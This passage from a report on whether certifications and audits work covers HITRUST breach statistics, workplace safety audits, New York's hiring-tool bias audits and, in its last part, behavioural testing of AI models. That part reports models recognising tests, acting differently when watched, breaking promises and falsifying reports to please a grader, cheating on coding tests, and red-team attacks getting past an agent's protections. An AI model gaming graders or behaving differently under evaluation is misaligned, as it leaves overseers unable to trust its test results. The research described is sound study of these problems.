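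Neither percentage shows whether certification works, because there is no group of similar uncertified products to compare them with. The closest comparison is between kinds of flaw. Certified products mostly had the same kinds as open-source software, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than fits in the space set aside for it.

Janovsky and colleagues compared products certified at different assurance levels of Common Criteria, where higher levels require stricter evaluation. If strictness helps, products at higher levels should have fewer or milder flaws. The overall level had almost no relationship with the number of vulnerabilities (a rank correlation of −0.02, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none). Higher levels were more clearly associated with lower average severity (−0.28). For six of the nine specific requirements they examined, including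 independent testing and vulnerability assessment, the correlation with severity was between −0.24 and −0.35.

This correlation of −0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the rankings, so they overstate the relationship by calling it strong. Vendors also choose the level they apply for, so the relationship could arise because those willing to pay for a strict evaluation already write better software. Still, two of the requirements linked to milder flaws involve someone outside the vendor testing the product, which gives some support to the view that what auditors do matters.

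The count of vulnerabilities is also a poor measure because a flaw enters the database only after somebody has found and published it, and people look hardest at popular products. A product with no known flaws may be secure, or nobody may have tried to attack it. The same could be true of an AI system with no reported incidents.

The scope of a certificate also complicates these comparisons. Janovsky and colleagues counted flaws in any part of a product, including parts outside the evaluation, arguing that buyers expect the certificate to cover the whole product. One certified network camera was evaluated on the assumption that its local network had no attackers.

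They also found 43 certificates that ended unusually early, within a year. Only two of these belonged to products with a published vulnerability, so vendors or authorities seem to end certificates early mostly for other reasons. Flawed products therefore stay in the records, where researchers can count them. It is less certain that the same is true of the best-known figures on certified security in the AI market, which come from HITRUST.

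### HITRUST's breach rates

HITRUST publishes the share of its certified environments that report a security breach each year. An environment is the set of systems that a certificate covers, which may be a small part of a company. The first figure, in 2024, was 0.64%, and the next was 0.59%. HITRUST's *2026 Trust Report* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 0.38%. These figures cover all of HITRUST's security certificates and are not specific to AI.

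HITRUST also states that 0.56% of certified environments reported a breach "over the prior four years". This is almost the same as the average of the four yearly rates, so it seems to be a yearly rate. A customer who relied on one certified environment for all four years would have faced about a 2.2% risk of a reported breach, if each year's risk was independent of the others.

HITRUST has to rely mostly on certified companies to report breaches. Their contracts require them to report any breach they identify in a certified environment. For the r2, HITRUST's most demanding certificate, the outside assessor also has to ask about breaches one year into the two-year certification. HITRUST also monitors public sources for breaches that nobody has reported to it.

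A company can report only the breaches it knows about. HITRUST cites an estimate that healthcare organisations take 279 days on average to identify a breach. At that pace, a hospital supplier breached in June 2025 would not find out until March 2026, so the figure for 2025 may still rise.

A certified company also has a reason not to report a breach. Under HITRUST's certification letters, a certificate's validity depends partly on there being no reportable breach. A supplier that reports one may therefore lose a certificate its customers demand, which gives it some incentive to decide that an incident was too minor to report. The same rule makes the breach rate harder to interpret. If HITRUST calculated the rate only from certificates still valid at the end of the year, the rate would exclude some breached environments. HITRUST explains how it learns of breaches, but not how it counts environments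 that have lost their certificates.

It also gives the rate without the number of environments it is based on. A fall from 0.64% to 0.38% could easily be luck if there were 1,000 environments, because it would mean about four breaches a year instead of six, but it would be a real improvement if there were 20,000.

The bigger problem is the comparison group. HITRUST sets its own rate beside four surveys in which 40% or more of organisations had been breached:

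| Who | What counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HITRUST-certified environments | A reported breach inside the certified environment | One year | 0.38% |
| British businesses, in a government survey | A breach or an attack | One year | 43% |
| Companies with revenue above $1 billion, in a KPMG survey | A cyberattack that led to a breach | "Recent" | 40% |
| American companies, in a Talker Research survey | A data breach | Not given | 43% |
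| Companies in a Munich Re survey | A cybersecurity breach | Not given | 47% |

The rows measure different things. The British survey counts attacks as well as breaches, so it could include a business that stopped an attack. At least two of the others seem to ask whether a company has ever had a breach. All four cover whole companies, which give an intruder many more ways in than a single certified environment does. A manager answering a survey also doesn't risk losing a certificate by reporting a breach.

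Selection bias is also likely, because a company that can afford an r2 assessment, which covers 387 requirements on average, probably already has a proper security team. HITRUST concedes that no central record of breaches exists, but it still claims "statistically proven outcomes", which the surveys cannot support.

HITRUST does have a reasonable case. The gap is so large that under-reporting alone is unlikely to explain it. Even if companies concealed nine breaches out of ten, the true rate for 2025 would be 3.8%, still far below 40%. Nor are all its customers low-risk, since about a quarter of its certificates are in healthcare, which attackers hit especially often. Certification might also reduce breaches, because HITRUST prescribes specific safeguards, updates them against the techniques attackers currently use, and reviews every assessment itself before issuing a certificate. In 2025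 it sent 14.2% of submissions back to the assessors, who are supervised more strictly on each assessment than a typical management system certifier is on each audit.

HITRUST also offers one comparison that does not depend on its customers' honesty. American healthcare organisations must report large breaches of patient data to the government, which published 710 of them in 2025. HITRUST checked the 50 largest and found that none had happened in a certified environment. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of American healthcare is certified. If certified environments made up 1% of the places where such a breach could happen, there would be a 61% chance of finding none among the 50 largest even if certification had no effect. If they made up 10%, the chance would be about 0.5%, and the result would be strong evidence that certified environments are safer. Checking the other 660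 breaches would also make the comparison more informative.

HITRUST is unusually well placed to run a better study because it holds every applicant's scores. An applicant needs at least 62 points in every domain to get an r2 certificate. Applicants whose lowest score is 61 are probably much like those whose lowest score is 63, except that only the second group gets the certificate. Comparing later breaches in the two groups would remove most of the selection effect, though HITRUST would need breach reports from companies it had turned down. Even without those reports, it could publish separate breach rates for its entry-level and most demanding certificates.

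### What a study of AI certificates would need

A similar study of ISO/IEC 42001 would be difficult now because hardly any company has held the certificate for three years, the length of the Danish follow-up. Researchers could still start collecting data, and they would need several kinds.

A list of certificate holders, with dates and scopes, is the easiest data to get. The international register that Bodkin and colleagues used already has much of this information for accredited certificates. Researchers would have to read the scopes carefully, because an incident in a product outside a certificate's scope is weak evidence about that certificate.

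Outcomes are harder to compare. The American injury study was possible because the government requires certified and uncertified workplaces to answer the same questions every year. AI has no such survey. Even for security breaches, which companies have had to report for years, public records are incomplete. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) found that 36 American states require companies to report breaches to a state agency, but only 21 make the reports public. Insurers might have better data on certificates such as ISO/IEC 27001 or Cyber Essentials, a British scheme for basic security. An insurer could compare claims from certified and uncertified clients with similar policies, as long as it also had both groups' claims from before the certified clients gained their certificates.

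Researchers could test the behaviour of AI systems themselves, as Edelman did in his comparison. They could give the same 10,000 prescriptions to certified and uncertified dosing assistants and count the dangerous answers. The comparison would not rely on anyone's reports, so differences in honesty and record-keeping would not affect it. If suppliers kept old versions available, researchers could also test the versions from before and after certification. These tests would catch ordinary mistakes but miss failures that a model suppresses when it detects a test.

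Researchers comparing certified and uncertified organisations would have to record which version of each AI system they tested. *SoK* (2026), a review of how Common Criteria evaluations fail, describes how AI components and continuous updates strain a scheme designed to evaluate one fixed configuration at one point in time. An outcome study has the same problem, because a new model can change the error rate for reasons unrelated to the certificate.

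Comparisons of incident counts would also need to account for how much each system is used. A certified assistant that serves 500 hospitals will probably produce more wrong doses than an uncertified one that serves two, even if it makes far fewer errors per prescription.

A study comparing incident rates might need a large sample. If 1% of uncertified firms have a serious incident each year and certification halves that risk, researchers would need about 4,700 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Direct tests need far fewer firms because each system can produce thousands of answers. But only a handful of companies develop leading models, and most of them already hold the certificate, so a study would have to concentrate on the many smaller companies that build products on those models.

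Comparisons would better separate the effects of certification from existing differences between firms if some firms got certified for reasons unrelated to how careful they are. Large customers could arrange this. Microsoft already requires ISO/IEC 42001 of some suppliers, according to Sigman. If a customer like Microsoft phased in such a requirement and chose at random which suppliers had to comply first, researchers could compare those suppliers with the ones still waiting. The customer would learn whether its requirement does any good, and every supplier would still end up certified.

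## Studies of what audits examine in practice

Comparing certified and uncertified organisations can show which group has fewer accidents, but not whether or how the auditors contributed to the difference. Some researchers have instead studied the audits themselves, by reading auditors' reports, interviewing the people involved and counting how many companies obey an audit law. Most of this work concerns workplace safety, because auditors have been checking safety management systems for decades and AI management systems for only about three years.

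### What auditors tell organisations to fix

In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae used content analysis to categorise 327 corrective actions, the changes that safety auditors had told organisations to make. They found only a weak connection between audits and physical improvements in safety, according to The Safety of Work, a podcast on which Hutchinson discussed the paper. Their subtitle describes audits as providing "comfort rather than treatment" for serious safety problems.

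Suppose an auditor tells the dosing firm to add a missing signature to its risk assessment and to stop the assistant from suggesting doses without a unit. The report lists both corrective actions as findings, but the first takes five minutes and only the second could plausibly prevent an overdose. If most of the actions in a set of reports are like the first, the auditors probably focused on paperwork.

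Content analysis can show what auditors pay attention to, but not whether harm fell. It can also mislead about attention, because an auditor might spend all day watching people work, find nothing wrong, and report only a missing signature. Some paperwork also matters a great deal, since correcting the maximum dose in a written procedure could save a life if staff follow it.

Hutchinson answered "Possibly, but it depends" to the question of whether audits improve the safety of work. He complained that some audits were "very poorly calibrated" for finding out about day-to-day work and its risks.

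Rae and the safety researcher David Provan had already proposed a way to think about this problem in *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019). The safety of work is how well an organisation's operations avoid harming people. Safety work is everything the organisation does in the name of safety, such as meetings, training, risk assessments and audits. They divide safety work into four kinds, which would look roughly like this at the dosing firm:

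| Kind of safety work | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social | To affirm that safety matters | The chief executive gives a speech about patients |
| Demonstrated | To show outsiders that the firm meets its obligations | The firm obtains an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| Administrative | To set rules for managing safety | The firm writes a procedure for testing doses |
| Physical | To change the work or its surroundings directly | An engineer installs a filter that blocks thousandfold overdoses |

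The first three can still make patients safer, but only if the procedure leads to a test, the test exposes an error, and the error leads to the filter. A firm can do a lot of safety work without ever adding the filter.

The distinction is awkward for regulators too. In Comcare's *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a session with Provan and Rae for an Australian workplace regulator, participants had to consider what evidence they rely on when they regulate management systems in the hope of influencing frontline work.

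Safety work has no safety value unless it reduces a risk or gives someone a more accurate picture of it. It is worse than useless if people believe in it, because they may stop looking for the problem. Audits are especially prone to this because their failures can go unnoticed. A nurse may notice a strange dose if the overdose filter breaks, but an audit that misses the broken filter produces a clean report that looks just like the report of a good audit.

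### Why audits drift towards documents

Documents can dominate an audit, even one designed around physical dangers. *Preventing fatal accidents in construction through the management of barriers* describes a field test in which the client on two building projects checked twelve activities against lists of safeguards. Of the 144 items that applied, 44 were unsatisfactory. Inadequate documentation accounted for 40 of these (91%), and the auditors based the other four on physical conditions they could observe.

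The projects therefore scored 69%, with all 40 undocumented items counted as failures. If the auditors had accepted those items and counted only the four physical deviations, the score would have been 97%. The checklists required documents where observation and interviews were not enough to judge a safeguard, so a missing document left open whether the safeguard worked, and neither score measures the share of safeguards that did.

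AI auditors have the same difficulty, since they can't see a dosing assistant's error rate by looking at it. But they can test the assistant cheaply and safely, whereas a construction auditor might have to load a scaffold until it collapsed.

In *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, Bjelle and Sydnes found a mismatch between what auditors examine and how companies stay safe. The companies in their case study relied largely on the experience of operational staff and wrote relatively little down. The auditors concentrated on formal documents and gathered their evidence from the higher levels of the organisation, where people set strategy and plan the work. Such an audit could underrate a company that works safely but keeps poor records, or overrate one that keeps good records but works unsafely. The case study shows how this can happen but doesn't establish how common it is.

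Auditors prefer documents because they have only a few days on site and need evidence that a second auditor could check. A signed and dated procedure is much easier to check than a conversation with an experienced nurse. Companies learn what auditors ask for and produce more of it, so over time they may standardise and record their work partly to make it easier to audit.

Allford's *The process safety audit* discusses the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and the fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, both in 2005. Official investigators criticised auditors for checking whether safety systems existed without properly checking whether they worked.

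These criticisms are probably fair, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae's *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (2024) analyses the counterfactual reasoning behind them, in which an investigator imagines a better audit and concludes that it would have caught the problem. The investigator already knows which gauge failed, while the auditor had a whole plant to look at. Inquiries also leave out plants that had equally shallow audits but no accident, so accident reports can explain how an audit missed something but can't show how often shallow audits lead to accidents.

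### How much depends on the auditor

Two auditors can also come away from the same site with different findings. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large brands. The auditors checked working conditions against codes of conduct, on matters such as child labour, pay and safety. They reported fewer violations when:

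- the audit team had less training or less experience
- everyone on the team was male
- an individual auditor had visited the factory before
- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

The result on payment fits the Gujarat trial, but the other three concern the people doing the audit. If training changes what an auditor reports, the competence rules in ISO/IEC 42006 could matter a lot. The result on repeat visits is worrying for certificates with yearly surveillance audits, because a certifier may well send the same person back. Returning auditors know the organisation and need less time to find their way around, but they may also stop looking where they found nothing last time, or become friendly with the staff.

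Short and colleagues did not assign auditors at random, so some of the differences could reflect which teams went to which factories. Unlike the Gujarat researchers, they also had no independent measurements to check the audits against. A team that reports more violations is probably more thorough, but it could also be fussier. Even so, there are so many audits, and the pattern is so plausible, that a buyer should want to know who carried out an audit as well as which firm they work for.

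Consistency between auditors is hard to achieve even with good training. The Institute for Work & Health's *OHS management audits differ in what they assess and how* reports that organisations providing comprehensive safety audits named consistency as one of their most important challenges. A 2005 review by Bigelow and Robson found very few cases where anyone had examined whether different auditors reach similar results. A certifier could easily test this for AI certificates by sending two teams to the same company a week apart, without letting them talk to each other, and comparing the nonconformities they find.

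An audit finding improves safety only if someone acts on it. *Process evaluation of the effects of patient safety auditing in hospital care* followed up audits of hospital departments, whose staff were mostly positive about the experience. Fifteen months after the audit visit, the departments had completely implemented only 21% of the improvements they intended to make. They had started late, which left about nine months for the work instead of the planned fifteen, and they were short of staff, time, data and computer support.

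Some of the remaining 79% may have been partly done. But the figure shows a problem with judging audits by the number of actions completed. Adding a signature takes minutes, while changing how a ward prescribes drugs can take a year, so an organisation that wants a good completion rate has a reason to prefer auditors who find trivial problems.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has the best-studied compulsory AI audit. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software.

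Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, a Local Law 144 audit examines what the system does. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by the highest rate for any group. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women. The rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although the employer might then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

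For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion, so it doesn't follow that about 95% of the employers were breaking it. Under the city's rules, software meets this test, roughly, if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its own use meets the test.

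Two companies might buy the same software to score job applicants. One interviews the ten applicants with the highest scores, so the law applies and it has to publish an audit. The other gives the scores to a recruiter who supposedly gives more weight to work experience, so it can decide that the law doesn't apply and publish nothing. If the recruiter actually just follows the scores, the company is breaking the law, but its website looks the same as that of a company that doesn't use such software.

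Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The share of covered employers that published the required audit could be anywhere from 4.6%, if the law applied to all 391 employers, to 100%, if it applied only to the 18 that published one. Checking employers' websites cannot narrow this range, because whether the law applies depends on how recruiters use the scores, which the websites don't show.

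The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring software may treat groups roughly equally, but an employer that gets a bad result also has a strong reason to reconsider whether the law applies to it. If it decides the law does not, outsiders will never see that audit. The outcome studies have the same selection problem, but here it affects which results are public.

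For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law and concluded that it had not created an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get the data they needed. Interviewees disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and Groves and colleagues identified four roles that auditors had adopted. They also blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition of the tools covered. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common each problem is, but they can reveal problems that counting websites can't, such as auditors working with incomplete data.

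The New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, later examined how the city enforced the law. Its December 2025 report compared the office's own checks of 32 companies with those of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The auditors had to call these "potential" for the same reason that Wright and colleagues could not count violations.

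The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. This was unlikely to work well, because an employer that considers itself outside the law doesn't have to tell applicants about its software, and applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. Even those who wanted to complain might not have got through. When the Comptroller's auditors tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools did not reach the right place.

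The law shows that a government can require behavioural evidence and make companies publish it. But the companies had a large say in whether they had to produce it. Voluntary certificates share this weakness, although a buyer can at least see from a certificate's scope which products are not covered.

### AI assurance providers today

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports that more than 524 companies worked in AI assurance in the country in 2024 and contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy. The department thought that contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed the barriers to wider use of AI.

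But independent firms are a relatively small part of this market, so the number 524 doesn't show how many companies would be willing and able to give a client bad news.

The roadmap identifies three problems for the independent firms. Buyers have little information for judging a provider's quality, the work requires an unusual mix of technical, legal and ethical knowledge, and clients may be unwilling to show an outsider their models and data. The department planned to form a group to develop a voluntary code of ethics for the profession and set out the skills it needs, and promised £11 million for new assurance methods. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026, so these plans may have changed.

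Access is also the main problem with assessments of the most advanced developers. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and on products anyone can use. Such assessments can produce valuable findings, such as that a model gives dangerous advice. But public information rarely shows the exact conditions of the developer's own tests, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

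Some developers give outsiders more access, usually under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. These contracts can give the developer substantial influence over when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor may publish. If a developer commissions five assessments and publishes only the three it likes, readers will get too favourable an impression, even if all five assessors were honest.

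Researchers who study AI audits often have the opposite complaint to Hutchinson and colleagues. Kim and colleagues cite work arguing that AI auditors concentrate too much on the model's outputs and so fail to understand the organisation around it. They also cite Mökander's observation that research on auditing processes and research on auditing the technology have developed largely separately. An AI company can therefore easily have its paperwork and its model audited by different teams that never share their findings. The first team might read that staff test every update for wrong doses while the second finds wrong doses in the latest update, and neither would realise that the testing procedure doesn't work.

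The assurance procedure that Kim and colleagues tried on a document-tagging tool and a housing tool is meant to combine the two. The assessor starts with a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life, from the decision to build it through monitoring it in use. The assessor then interviews those people, using a set of questions for each role, and examines the data, model and test results. A scoring guide covers how well the team followed good practice and how good the results were. The final report includes recommendations for improving the system.

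Kim and colleagues found that the procedure worked in both organisations and revealed problems specific to each system. They also found that assessors need flexibility in how they apply it, and that the timing of an assessment matters. They interviewed six experts for an outside view of whether the procedure seemed useful and practical.

This is encouraging but early evidence. The researchers applied the procedure themselves, and people who design a method are likely to use it better than others would. They also can't tell how many problems they missed, because nobody knows how many the two systems had. A harder test would be to plant twenty known faults in a system, some in the records and some in the model, and give the system to several assessors who had no part in designing the procedure.

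## Experiments on models: what behavioural tests add and miss

An assessor who tests an AI system directly can observe its behaviour instead of inferring it from the supplier's records. AIUC-1 already requires such tests by outside parties for AI agents. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that testing can provide much of the evidence that process audits miss, but that a good test result can mislead in several ways.

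### Finding flaws and getting them fixed

A single success proves that a model can do something. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to break into. Kovacs reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the hardest range AISI had built. Paperwork could not have established this as firmly. A failure would have been weaker evidence of what the models can't do, because a model can fail for lack of attempts or good tools, or because it deliberately underperforms.

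Tests also expose flaws that the developer can fix. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary work with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of that account, reports that CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and acts for the user. CAISI's demonstration attack got past the product's protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

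CAISI's test showed that ChatGPT Agent's protections worked poorly against one attack. An auditor who checked only whether the agent had protections would have correctly recorded that it did, but would not have found this weakness.

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before the company released ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5. It tested weekly and had access to non-public tools, which helped OpenAI make improvements faster. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that Anthropic also gave its models to government researchers, who found previously undiscovered weaknesses. These accounts are good evidence that testing leads to fixes, but because they come mainly from the developers, they give little indication of how many flaws the testers missed.

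When the conditions are clear, a test can also measure an error rate. If the dosing assistant gets 12 of 10,000 test prescriptions wrong, its true error rate on prescriptions like those is probably between 6 and 21 in 10,000. The hospital can compare that range with the highest rate it will accept, which it couldn't do if it knew only that testing took place. The true rate may be above zero even if the test finds no errors, since the range after *n* error-free trials still extends to about 3/*n*.

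### Attackers who change their approach

Many safety tests are fixed lists of prompts. This makes them easy to repeat and useful for comparing models, but a real attacker who gets a refusal will try something else.

In the earlier red-teaming example, 40 of 200 attempts to extract patient records succeeded. Suppose the dosing firm blocks those 40 attacks, runs the same 200 again, and finds no leaks. This shows that the firm blocked 40 known attacks, but it provides very little evidence that the system would resist a new one, which somebody will invent after studying the new filter.

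CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent was closer to what a real attacker does, because its testers looked for new weaknesses. They found two, neither of which could have been on a list of known attacks. A success rate of about 50% also understates the risk from repeated attempts, since five independent attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success.

Fixed tests also get easier as models improve. In its safety report on ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI said it planned to stop publishing results from an older set of test conversations and to use a new set with many more exchanges per conversation. ChatGPT Agent had done about as well as the earlier model o3 on the older set. OpenAI expected lower scores on the new set because it had designed it to be harder. The same product from a supplier could therefore score very well on one test and worse on another.

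A low count of successful attacks can understate the risk, even when a skilled team runs the tests. The safety organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found only three partial vulnerabilities, according to VentureBeat. But it criticised the product for relying heavily on monitoring, which could become a single point of failure. An attacker who disabled the monitoring might do far more damage than the three partial vulnerabilities suggest.

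These cases show that a fixed test can miss what a determined attacker would find, but not how much it misses. To measure that, someone would have to test the same version of a product with both a fixed list of attacks and a team of attackers given a set amount of time. A buyer who sees a red-teaming result should at least ask how long the attackers had and whether they could change tactics after a failure.

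### One right answer and reliable answers

A system can also be less reliable than its test score suggests when nobody is attacking it. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The researchers gave them to 18 models and measured success in three ways:

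| What counted as success | Result for the five best models |
|---|---|
| A right answer on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one right answer to a family of questions over several tries | 100% |
| Consistently right answers across repeated tries and related versions | 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8% |

The five best models could therefore solve every family, but on average they did not consistently solve about one family in seven. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

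Some fall in the score is unavoidable when a model must be right every time rather than once. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter measure is still more relevant to a hospital, which needs every dose to be right. If the dosing firm's records show 97% correct answers, an auditor should ask how many times staff ran each prescription and whether they varied how the drug and weight were written.

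Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that models find difficult, keeping a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The 86% average therefore does not estimate how reliable these models are in ordinary use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so an assistant that reads typed prescriptions might do much better than one that reads photographs of handwritten ones.

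Humanity's First Exam will probably become less informative as developers learn from it. Rojas reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026) that Google DeepMind launched the exam with a three-week public contest, offering $50,000 in prizes for finding other tasks that defeat the best models. The contest should help keep the questions difficult.

### Models that recognise a test

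All these results are more useful if a model behaves the same way in use as it does in the test. A model that can tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, could behave differently in use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which was which. Their score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

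The models in this experiment answered a direct question about a finished record. A model that can spot a test when asked may never think about it while working, so Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. That limit holds only if the models answered honestly. The real-use records came from public sources and may not resemble a developer's actual traffic.

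It is much less clear how often models act on their suspicions. *SayDo* (2026) examined the written reasoning of models controlling simulated robots for signs of suspicion. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the other hazardous episodes. If suspicion caused the difference, tests would underestimate how often the robot behaves unsafely in real use. But the model may have been more suspicious of the most obviously dangerous tasks. *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes, and in one episode it may have made the model's behaviour worse. The model recognised a simulated test and considered refusing an instruction to pour something, but reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured.

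Researchers get better evidence about causes when they change a model's awareness directly, but those results are mixed too:

- Adding or removing statements such as "this is a test" in the reasoning of models with public weights had at most small effects on their answers, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which reviews earlier work.
- Anthropic suppressed signs of awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 by adjusting its internal activity. In some cases this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports.

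Deleting a model's statement about a test does not necessarily remove its recognition of the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on six models, and in every one the probes separated test prompts from ordinary prompts better than chance. An auditor therefore can't rule out evaluation awareness just because a model never mentions a test.

According to the same paper, at least one third-party evaluator has already declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment, meaning how well the model's aims match its developer's intentions. The model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Declining was right, but it left the developer with a record of an outside evaluation that reached no conclusion.

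More realistic tests might help, but realism can be dangerous when the model has real tools. AISI tightened its controls on internet access after agents acted against real people during a cyber test in July 2026. The tighter controls make its tests safer, but may also make them easier for models to distinguish from real use.

### Training a model to please its grader

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training reinforces behaviour that scored well. This can produce a model that does what its developer wants, or one that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour the developer wants, both models get the same test results.

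Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, taken from different stages of one training run. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty, while the other's swapped these preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on them.

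Each copy then had to complete a coding task after promising a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could keep the promise or break it to finish the task. The researchers ran each condition about 300 times and counted the broken promises:

| Stage of training | Copy told that the grader rewards finishing | Copy told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
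| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any documents. Its behaviour changed mainly because it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A tester who saw only that copy would have found that it kept its promise 91% of the time, and might have concluded that it valued honesty.

The researchers saw a similar pattern in a second task, in which the model had an incentive to falsify a report. They also compared how much the grader, users, company leaders and European law each influenced the model's harmless choices of coding style. The grader's influence grew during training, while the balance among the other three changed comparatively little. The later versions are therefore unlikely to have simply become better at following any instructions they found in the documents.

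This is strong evidence that training can make good behaviour depend on what a model expects to be graded on, but it comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. OpenAI did not sell these versions to customers, and the extra training could have changed them in ways the researchers did not intend. But Højmark and colleagues cite a related finding about a released model. The independent evaluator METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

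The result matters for certificates because a management system encourages a company to choose a test, set a pass mark and improve its product until it passes. This works well for most software. But if a model tailors its answers to its grader, the company may raise the score without making the model more honest, and its records would still show steady improvement.

### Changes after the test

A test result applies to the model version tested, with the instructions and tools it had at the time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", because developers adjust models and the surrounding software, and people change how they use them.

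The grader experiment illustrates how large such a change can be. The two copies of the late version were identical until the researchers trained them on different documents, after which one broke its promise almost ten times as often as the other. Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had taught, through further training, to cheat on coding tests. In one comparison, the grader's average influence on coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Knowing how somebody retrained a model is therefore not enough to predict the effect.

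The researchers either wanted to change the models' beliefs or studied models known to cheat, so a routine update will usually have a much smaller effect. But a supplier that trains the dosing assistant on a hospital's own guidelines can't assume that the assistant's old safety results still hold.

Small changes to instructions and tools can also matter. Suppose the hospital tells the assistant to give doses in millilitres instead of milligrams, then connects it to the pharmacy's ordering system. The model is the same, but these changes create two risks that the original tests didn't cover. The assistant could use the wrong concentration for a medicine when calculating the volume, and a wrong answer could become an order before a nurse sees it.

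Even a successful fix makes a test result out of date. After OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent, CAISI's success rate of about 50% no longer described the product, and someone had to test the repaired version to find the new rate.

Outside testers may not get a new version before its release. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that AISI would not get access to new models from either OpenAI or Anthropic. The institute evidently still had some access by December, since GPT-6.2 Astra has attempted its cyber range. But its access depends on the developers' cooperation, and its results for one version are weak evidence about the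 next.

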